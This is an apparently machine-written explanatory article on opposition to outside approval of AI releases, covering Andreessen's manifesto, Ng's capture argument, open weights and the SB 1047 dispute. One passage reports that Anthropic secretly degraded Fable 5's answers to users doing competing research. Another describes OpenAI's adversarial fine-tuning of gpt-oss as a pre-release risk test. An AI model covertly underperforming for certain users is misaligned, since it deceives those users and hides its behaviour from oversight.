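# Accelerationist and Industry Opposition to Outside Control over AI Releases

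## Outside approval of AI models and the accelerationist case against it

Companies that build AI models have mostly decided for themselves when a model is fit for release. Outside gatekeeping would give another body, usually a government agency, the power to delay a release, attach conditions to it or block it. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because these are the most likely to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or to escape human control. Supporters of gatekeeping doubt that a firm racing its rivals can judge whether its own product is too dangerous to release. Opponents argue that delay itself causes harm, that approval rules protect large firms from smaller competitors, that review is unsuited to models anyone can download, and that no outside body knows enough to judge.

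### Kinds of outside control

Outside control comes in several strengths, and only the strongest amounts to approval in the full sense.

| Kind of control | How it works | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The developer writes and publishes its own safety rules | None, unless a law penalises firms that break their rules |
| Incident reporting | The developer tells an authority about serious failures | None; the report follows the failure |
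| Independent audit | An outside organisation checks whether the developer follows its stated rules | Indirect, through penalties or publicity |
| Pre-release testing | An outside body tests the model before the public gets it | Depends on whether that body may act on the results |
| Licensing | The developer needs official permission to release the model, or to operate at all | Complete |

Frameworks and testing schemes usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or limits begin to apply. In the case of cyberattacks, a developer might promise to add specified protections before releasing any model that can break into a well-defended company network.

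Even the weaker kinds of outside control are hard to write well. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI points out that this duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository for the Ruby programming language, and the institute thinks uncertainty about the law's scope may be part of the reason.

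Testing can also easily become licensing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order worked in practice as compulsory licensing. As evidence, he noted that the government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI had restricted GPT 5.6 to a few US companies, apparently at the government's request.

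Opponents differ in which rows of the table they reject. Ball opposes licensing but would accept audits. Under his proposal, as SmarterX summarises it, government-certified auditors would check each company against the safety framework it had published. He had already argued for similar rules with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which proposed that statutes cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses.

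### Who the opponents are

Accelerationists hold that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible, and they regard delay itself as the harm. Start-up investors, chiefly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), stress the cost of compliance to small companies. Open-source advocates defend open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change them. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so rules that assume a company can shut its model down are hard to apply. Policy writers like Ball accept that the risks are real but still distrust government approval. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, most obviously Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist who co-founded a16z.

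The policy writers start from very different premises than Andreessen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast, Ball described himself as a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still worries about where AI leads. He fears that early rules will lock society into a bad arrangement. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. Neither position depends on AI being safe. Ball also has a stake in the issue, because he has since announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would build a policy team at that company.

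### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published on 16 October 2023, is the fullest statement of the accelerationist view. It presents an argument in about 5,000 words, mostly through short declarations that begin "We believe".

The accelerationist case starts from growth, which Andreessen says has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. In his view, "everything good is downstream of growth", so whatever holds back technology holds back everything else.

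The next argument, about markets, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that prices bring it together in a way no planner could. Andreessen puts this in its strongest form: "The center, abstracted away from both the buyer and the seller, knows nothing." On this view, an agency that approves AI models is a small planning bureau that cannot foresee what people would have done with a model it held back.

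The analogy is weaker for danger than for usefulness. A price reflects a product's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but not the loss to a hospital when a third party uses the product to attack its computers. Also, at least before release, the company that trained a model has most of the knowledge about what it can do. That is a reason to think the developer knows more than a regulator, but not that the market knows more than either.

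Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver", able to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been suppressed "a form of murder". Because he believes delay kills, he counts the ideas and institutions that cause it as enemies: bureaucracy, "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and above all the Precautionary Principle, the doctrine that society should hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. His main historical example is civilian nuclear power, whose obstruction he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

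Because the list includes "risk management", it rules out most of the table above, since even a voluntary safety framework is risk management. But the manifesto is a general philosophy and contains no procedure for judging a dangerous model. Andreessen does not propose a test or say who would run one, and he does not discuss what a developer should do if it finds that its own model could, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen. He comes closest in a line that favours "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions", which presumably means the developer. He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created, which assumes that enough people survive the problem to solve it.

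The online movement closest to the manifesto is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, who writes as "Beff Jezos". Andreessen never names the movement, but he professes "accelerationism", takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, and includes two e/acc accounts, one of them Verdon's, in a closing list of "patron saints". The journalist David Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called it an effective-accelerationist manifesto. Andreessen's firm, a16z, was still promoting the text on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation between its founders about the essay.

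### Counting the lives that delay costs

Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. Andreessen gives no figures for the lives AI might save or end. The following calculation uses assumed inputs for illustration.

About 62 million people die each year, so a 30-day delay spans about 5.1 million deaths. Suppose AI would have prevented a tenth of them. The delay then costs about 510,000 lives. To find what the review must achieve in return, divide that number by the number of people alive:

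510,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00006, or about 0.006 per cent

With 8.2 billion people alive, the review breaks even when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.006 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 16,000.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. If AI would have prevented one death in a hundred, the delay loses 51,000 lives, and the review must lower the risk by 0.0006 percentage points to break even. If AI would have prevented half of deaths, the delay loses about 2.5 million lives, and the review must lower the risk by 0.03 points. The reduction in risk is the chance that the model would cause the disaster multiplied by the chance that the review prevents it. For a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, a review breaks even if it averts one such disaster in sixteen. For a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance, even a perfect review saves only 82,000 lives on average,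 while the delay loses 510,000. A review that leads to no changes saves no one and still causes the full delay. Waiting is harder to justify for smaller disasters. If the event would kill ten million people, a 30-day review must lower its chance by about five percentage points.

A tenth is probably an overestimate for any single release. People keep the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the difference between the two. Delaying a model by a month delays a new drug by a month only if the drug was waiting on the model rather than on the clinical trial. Reviewers could also give medical researchers early access. However, if each delayed model postpones the next one, the delays add up and could total much more than a month.

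In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) formalises the argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average without it, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

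But choosing whether to launch now or never is different from choosing how long to wait. When Bostrom's model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best policy depends on how high the risk is at the start and how fast it falls. If the initial risk is low, it is best to launch at once, or after a couple of months if safety work is moving exceptionally fast. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a matter of years, but less than ten. When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is again best because waiting reduces the risk so little, unless the risk is extreme and hardly falls at all, in which case it is best never to launch. Bostrom describes the policy that suits many of these cases as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run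 pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom thus supports Andreessen's premise that waiting leads to deaths but undercuts the conclusion that any slowing is a kind of killing. He counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations, which would weigh heavily in favor of caution, for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

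### Replies from other optimists

Some of the more useful criticism came from people who liked the manifesto. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed it, then restated its techno-optimism in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* on his blog, Noahpinion. Smith separates passive optimism, the belief that technology will improve life whatever anyone does, from active optimism, which he holds and which says that technology will improve life if people choose the right policies.

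Smith's main disagreement with Andreessen is over how to interpret the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. Andreessen takes it as proof that markets are generous. Smith thinks it means that markets produce too little innovation, because the people who pay for it collect so little of the benefit. Governments have to make up the difference, as they did with the internet, the Human Genome Project and the Covid vaccines. He therefore removes statism and bureaucracy from Andreessen's list of enemies. His example is NEPA, an American environmental law that lets private citizens delay a building project in court for years; a competent agency would rule on each project faster. Smith does not apply this argument to AI models, but it extends to them fairly naturally, since a good approval office might delay releases less than a bad one,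 or than years of lawsuits.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, partly agrees with Andreessen's manifesto. He accepts that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and that US drug regulators are far too slow. But he disagrees with Andreessen about AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that could overtake humanity and might exterminate it. He also disputes that a "techno-capital machine" solved past environmental problems unprompted. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and city air got cleaner because people set out to clean it.

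Buterin's alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Its followers would speed up technologies that make attack harder, such as air filtration, rapid vaccine production and secure operating systems, so that safety depends less on a central authority. This also puts him at odds with licensing, which he fears would concentrate AI in a few hands. He reports nine small online polls, which asked about three possible monopolists on each of three platforms. Majorities preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly for any one group. The polls are weak evidence about the public because respondents chose whether to take part, but they do show that a person can reject licensing and still favour slowing down.

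AI safety researchers objected that there might not be enough time to build defences. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, found this the most compelling criticism he had received. His first answer is legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need three signatures each week from international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. This power would be far more drastic than a licence over one model, but its holders could not use it to favour one company.

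Andreessen's side has answered in several ways. According to a LessWrong post, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon told the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy that he did not oppose policy and better institutions as such, but thought it "far too early". Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time was right, which capability thresholds are meant to determine. A commentary in Fortune (2024) argues that policymakers should look for the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. It says decades of law already cover those systems. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), Verdon and Buterin discussed whether acceleration can be steered at all. If it cannot, Buterin's programme of choosing which technologies to speed up cannot work.

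Waiting for evidence works best when mistakes are reversible. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introducing *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview with a16z's policy head Matt Perault, said that secret research and untested training runs could do surprising and irreversible harm, for which prevention was the only viable remedy. The firm often responds to calls for prevention by asking who profits from it. Its *The Precautionary Empire* describes campaigners for oversight as a coalition of "baptists and bootleggers": idealists who believe they are protecting the public, and opportunists who know they are protecting their market share.

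## Regulatory capture and open models: the arguments of Andrew Ng and open-source advocates

Even before the government interventions of 2026, critics suspected that large firms welcome rules because rules keep out rivals. The best known of these critics in AI is Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. He fears what economists call regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out competitors. Ng's open-source allies add that review before release does not suit models that anyone can download and change.

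### From fear of extinction to licensing

In an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider. He said lobbyists then used that fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) adds that he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation.

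Ng and open-source advocates argue that large firms spread fear of extinction, which leads legislators to require licences. A licence involves lawyers, tests and paperwork, and these costs vary little with the size of the firm. They say this shuts out small firms and open-source projects, some of which have no revenue. Only the claim about spreading fear concerns motives, and the costs would burden small firms just as heavily if every executive and legislator were sincere.

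Andreessen had published a similar argument that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which uses the same pairing of Baptists and bootleggers as his firm's attack on campaigners for oversight. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase to describe support for bans on alcohol, which removed the bootleggers' legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more inside a government-approved cartel. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that they can use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

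Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, made the argument to a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023 (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He warned that incumbents would exploit a licensing system to sideline start-ups, and that if only a few companies controlled AI, they could use it to manipulate society or rewrite history.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His case shows that companies did not simply invent the fear, though some may still exploit it. Elon Musk replied that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If he is right, a rule could cover those clusters and exempt startups.

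### The cost of compliance

The table compares a hypothetical rule that costs every developer $2 million a year with a version that exempts firms with revenue of $500 million or less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
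| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the cut-off, no firm spends more than 0.4 per cent of its revenue on compliance, whereas without it the smallest firm would spend a share a thousand times as large as the biggest firm's. Compliance would have to cost $100 million a year for a firm at the cut-off to bear the 20 per cent burden on which Ng's argument depends.

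A compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the amount of calculation used in training, would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which a revenue threshold would miss. The $2 million fee would still be small beside the laboratory's other costs. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and $2 million is 0.2 per cent of $1 billion.

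The remaining argument has less to do with fees. Delay hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with twenty, and an official who can withhold approval can use that power to favour friends. A small, exempt firm may also depend on a model that a larger company publishes for free. If review leads the larger company to stop publishing, the small firm suffers despite its exemption.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

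If the leading laboratories wanted licensing to keep out competitors, their requests to lawmakers should show it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. By June 2026 he opposed the idea, and urged Congress to reject compulsory approval and instead give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

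In September OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting. The rules would apply to a handful of frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups, small developers and most researchers. Stanciuc's (2026) news report, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists compulsory evaluation gates before deployment, but Lehane mentions such a gate only as OpenAI's internal practice for its Astra model.

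Anthropic has moved steadily towards supporting more outside control. Until 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed only transparency laws, partly on grounds similar to Andreessen's. He cited Hayek's point about what regulators cannot know, and thought that early rules might miss the real dangers. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he declared that the risks had arrived and proposed compulsory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

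On 30 November he went further, with five principles for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that they include evaluators embedded in AI companies and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the government could stop a model from being trained at all, and considers this close to a licence to train.

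This record supports the capture theory only in part. OpenAI argued against approvals just as Washington was debating them, which is odd for a firm that hopes licensing will protect it. Both companies' proposals would exempt small developers, so neither creates the barrier in the first column of figures above. Anthropic's request for blocking power fits the theory better. But in June 2026 Anthropic was itself the target of federal export restrictions, which led it to switch off its Fable 5 model for every user, and five months later it was asking for stronger powers.

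The narrower suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models for commercial reasons is harder to dismiss. Both companies sell access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models compete with them. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that critics of the resulting scrutiny included the Trump adviser David Sacks. In November, Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) noted that the warnings came as Chinese open models eroded the laboratories' commercial lead. Exempting small firms does not address this concern, because a frontier rule would still cover the competitors that publish open models near the frontier.

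### Motives on both sides

A company that profits from alarm deserves less trust when it warns of a danger that nobody else can check. But its motive doesn't matter if others can verify the danger, as when an independent tester finds that a model can break into a hospital's network.

Some supporters of binding rules also have no models to sell. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for the government, not AI companies, to set enforceable safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

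Opponents of rules have interests too. a16z invests in start-ups, which would bear the compliance costs it warns about. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described the interests of several companies that defended open models that summer. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Replit, which builds its services on other firms' models, welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models a company can offer. Anyone who rejects Amodei's case because Anthropic would profit from it has to reject these companies' case as well. It is more useful to scrutinize the design of a rule, such as who writes the tests and whether a developer can appeal.

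### Ng's letters of June 2026

By June 2026, Ng's view of the risk had changed more than his view of regulation. In The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, he called the White House's new order on voluntary testing "a reasonable compromise", though a close call. The order followed the appearance of Mythos, an Anthropic model much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities in code. Ng expects such tools to help defenders in the end, because defenders can use them to find and patch their own bugs. Until then, attackers can exploit flaws that nobody has had the resources to fix. He called this a legitimate risk, unlike human extinction, which he still attributes to science fiction.

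Ng also worried that lobbyists could exploit a real risk more effectively than an imaginary one. His example is hair braiding. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, although the danger is little more than lice or an infection. Ng would prefer no rule to that one, and he advises governments to slow down if they doubt their ability to strike a balance. The braiding licence burdens everyone in the trade and prevents very little harm, so the comparison works well against broad rules but less well against a rule for a few laboratories whose products pose a risk that Ng himself takes seriously.

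Later that month, Ng (2026) criticised both Anthropic and the government in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable 5 for building competing language models. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to users it detected doing such research. After protests, it disclosed the practice but kept the restriction. Ng accused the company of using "safety" arguments to hinder competitors. He also opposed the export controls on Fable 5, predicting that they would push other countries towards open models that nobody could take away.

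The Fable 5 restriction is probably Ng's best evidence for the motive he alleged in 2023. However, Anthropic imposed it on its own customers without a regulator's help, so it shows what a dominant developer can do when nobody outside the company has a say.

### The open-weights letter

The argument over open models intensified in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and opposed "premature restrictions on open models".

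The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these leading sellers of closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed the next day, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. a16z and Amazon had signed, but Anthropic had not, and The Next Web quoted a critic who attributed Anthropic's absence to its commercial strategy.

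Amodei gave his reasons in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open models. Forbidding American businesses to use them, he argued, would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about criminal misuse, which rarely comes from legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and strengthen competition. But he doubted their claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release.

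The two sides are closer than the dispute over signatures suggests, and OpenAI has both signed the letter and asked for mandatory testing. They differ mainly on timing. The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which means waiting until harm has occurred. A developer can withdraw a closed model at that point, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The signatories themselves accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

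### Objections to reviewing open models

Open-source software has a reputation for security partly because anyone can read the code. Casado told the Senate that the same scrutiny would protect open AI models, with thousands or even millions of people looking for flaws. But a skilled reader can follow the instructions in source code line by line, while nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Casado was wrong to say that recent advances had solved this "blackbox" problem, because researchers can still explain only parts of what a large model computes.

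Open weights let outside researchers record a model's internal activity, retrain it and check whether its safeguards survive, without asking the developer. If they find a flaw, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one, whereas most users of ordinary software install patches. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. The case for openness is stronger in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model to repair their systems. Defenders still benefit from a head start, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides by giving vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the cyber concerns credible, but warns that restricted access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

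Academics have a particular stake in open models because few universities can afford to train large ones. Casado argued that without open models academics would drop out of the field, and Konwinski says they already have almost no access to the most advanced systems. A rule that covered only frontier models would not affect most of the tools they use, since most open models, as Lehane observes, compete on cost and control. For the models it did cover, a law could guarantee researchers supervised access, but that would be a poorer substitute if the developer decided who qualified. Anthropic's treatment of AI researchers who used Fable 5 gives researchers reason to worry about this.

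Another objection is that approval means little once users can alter the model. Anyone with the weights can retrain it, merge it with another model or strip out its safeguards, which makes it unclear what the reviewer approved. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, contained rules on this. The reply is that a reviewer should test both the version the developer submits and what a competent attacker could turn it into. OpenAI ran such a test in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss models. Its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks, then measured the result. The method depends on how well the reviewer guesses the attacker's skill and budget, both of which will grow after the release.

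The last objection is that letting only a few companies control powerful models is itself dangerous. The letter's signatories describe closed providers as single points of failure, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 supported their point. A hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. Users can depend on an open model because nobody can withdraw it, but for the same reason nobody can undo a mistaken release. The usual reply is that society can correct concentration later, unlike a release, by publishing the weights or regulating the companies that hold them. This is a good argument for a short delay but a weak one for an indefinite delay, because companies become harder to regulate the longer they hold power.

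### Marginal risk

Whether an open release is too dangerous depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. The Fortune commentary mentioned earlier urged policymakers to consider this. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is with existing tools such as web search, and asks how well existing defences cope. The assessor then estimates how much risk the open model adds and how easily defenders could respond. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

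OpenAI's 2025 experiment produced better evidence, and its results made publishing gpt-oss a reasonable choice. Even after the hostile retraining, the model performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and it added at most a little to what other open models could already do in biology.

A finding like that soon goes out of date. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* recounts that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and OpenAI limited a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model then would have given the public abilities it had no access to. Once Kimi K3 was available to download, a second open model with the same abilities would have added almost nothing. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, and Amodei concedes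 that testing would need China's participation to be effective.

The test is therefore strict for the first developer to publish an ability and lenient for the next. A long series of releases can also pass, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if together they increase risk greatly. Models still need testing before release, because an assessor cannot estimate what a model adds without measuring what it can do. Measuring after publication is too late, because the model is by then one of the tools attackers already have.

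## The campaign against California's SB 1047 and what followed

In 2024 California's legislature tried to require developers to test the largest models before release. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after a campaign that a16z helped lead. Neither the July text nor the final one required the state to approve each model, though many opponents argued as though it would have to.

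### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also placed duties on any company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

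Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have forbidden release. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

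The developer judged the risk itself, and its signed statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release. The Attorney General could then sue. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation ($10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million) and 30 per cent for later ones. Penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

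The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an injunction, which might in principle have halted a release. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. So the bill let outsiders block a release only in an emergency, and only through a court.

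The California Legislature's text of 3 July was stricter in most respects. It created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and required a senior officer of each developer to certify compliance to the agency under penalty of perjury. Developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, a less familiar legal standard than reasonable care, and they could face penalties before any harm occurred. But developers could still submit the first certification up to 30 days after release, and the division had no power to refuse it.

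### a16z's letter of August 2024

On 1 July 2024, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of misleading founders about the bill. He said SB 1047 required no licence or permission to train or release a model. a16z (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. The table compares the letter's main claims with the bill's wording, Wiener's earlier answers and the amendments of 15 August.

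| a16z's claim | July text | Wiener's answer | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill covers start-ups | $100 million floor for new models, but no dollar floor for fine-tuning | Only models that cost over $100 million, or massive fine-tuning, bring duties | $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| Perjury will deter developers | Certification "under penalty of perjury" | Perjury is a deliberate lie, not a wrong prediction | Ordinary signed statement, no perjury clause |
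| Liability will grow | Penalties for any violation from 2026 | Victims can already sue; the bill adds only suits by the Attorney General after a catastrophe | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
| The "kill switch" burdens new models | Shutdown duty covers "a covered model" and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | It reaches only models in the developer's control | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
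| The bill favours closed models | Advisory committee on open-source AI, which may suggest tax credits | The committee and a board seat support open source | Developer answers only for harm it caused or materially enabled |

The claim about start-ups was mostly wrong. a16z pointed out that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but raising that much is not the same as spending it to train one model. It also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the duties fell on developers, whom the July text defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the compute threshold.

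a16z argued that the thresholds would soon cover small firms. It counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, GPT-4. Sixteen months earlier there had been none, and training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, while the one for new models was 10^26, which Wiener said no publicly released model had reached.

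The growth rate of training compute was a better argument. At 4.1-fold a year, the largest training runs go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the bill would soon have covered several models, though not necessarily any trained by start-ups. a16z cited Moore's Law, under which computing gets steadily cheaper, but because the bill exempted models below a cost floor, falling prices would have helped small firms. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a model of that size would no longer be covered.

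a16z was right about fine-tuning, though. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, which was beyond most start-ups in 2024 but would not have stayed so. The July text also let the Frontier Model Division lower that threshold. The amendments closed the gap with a $10 million floor that no agency could change.

a16z conceded that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, but objected that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. That objection was reasonable, and much more careful than Y Combinator's false claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win, so removing the clause may have changed little.

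a16z had the better of the argument about liability. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The July text, dated two days after his letter, had no such condition for penalties. The amendments brought the bill much closer to his description, at a price: Brookings judged that the change, which Anthropic had requested, significantly weakened the bill's protection. The amendments also answered a16z's fear that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, by exempting those documents.

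The "kill switch" dispute was about whether a developer's shutdown duty continued after a model left its possession. Wiener said earlier amendments had made it "crystal clear" that it did not. But the July text limited the duty to models under the developer's control only for derivatives, not for "a covered model" itself. Brookings called the wording ambiguous, because the bill also counted unmodified copies as derivatives. The final version added the limit for covered models. a16z also argued that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody can tell before training whether the bill will cover a model. This argument is weak, because developers budget for a $100 million training run in advance.

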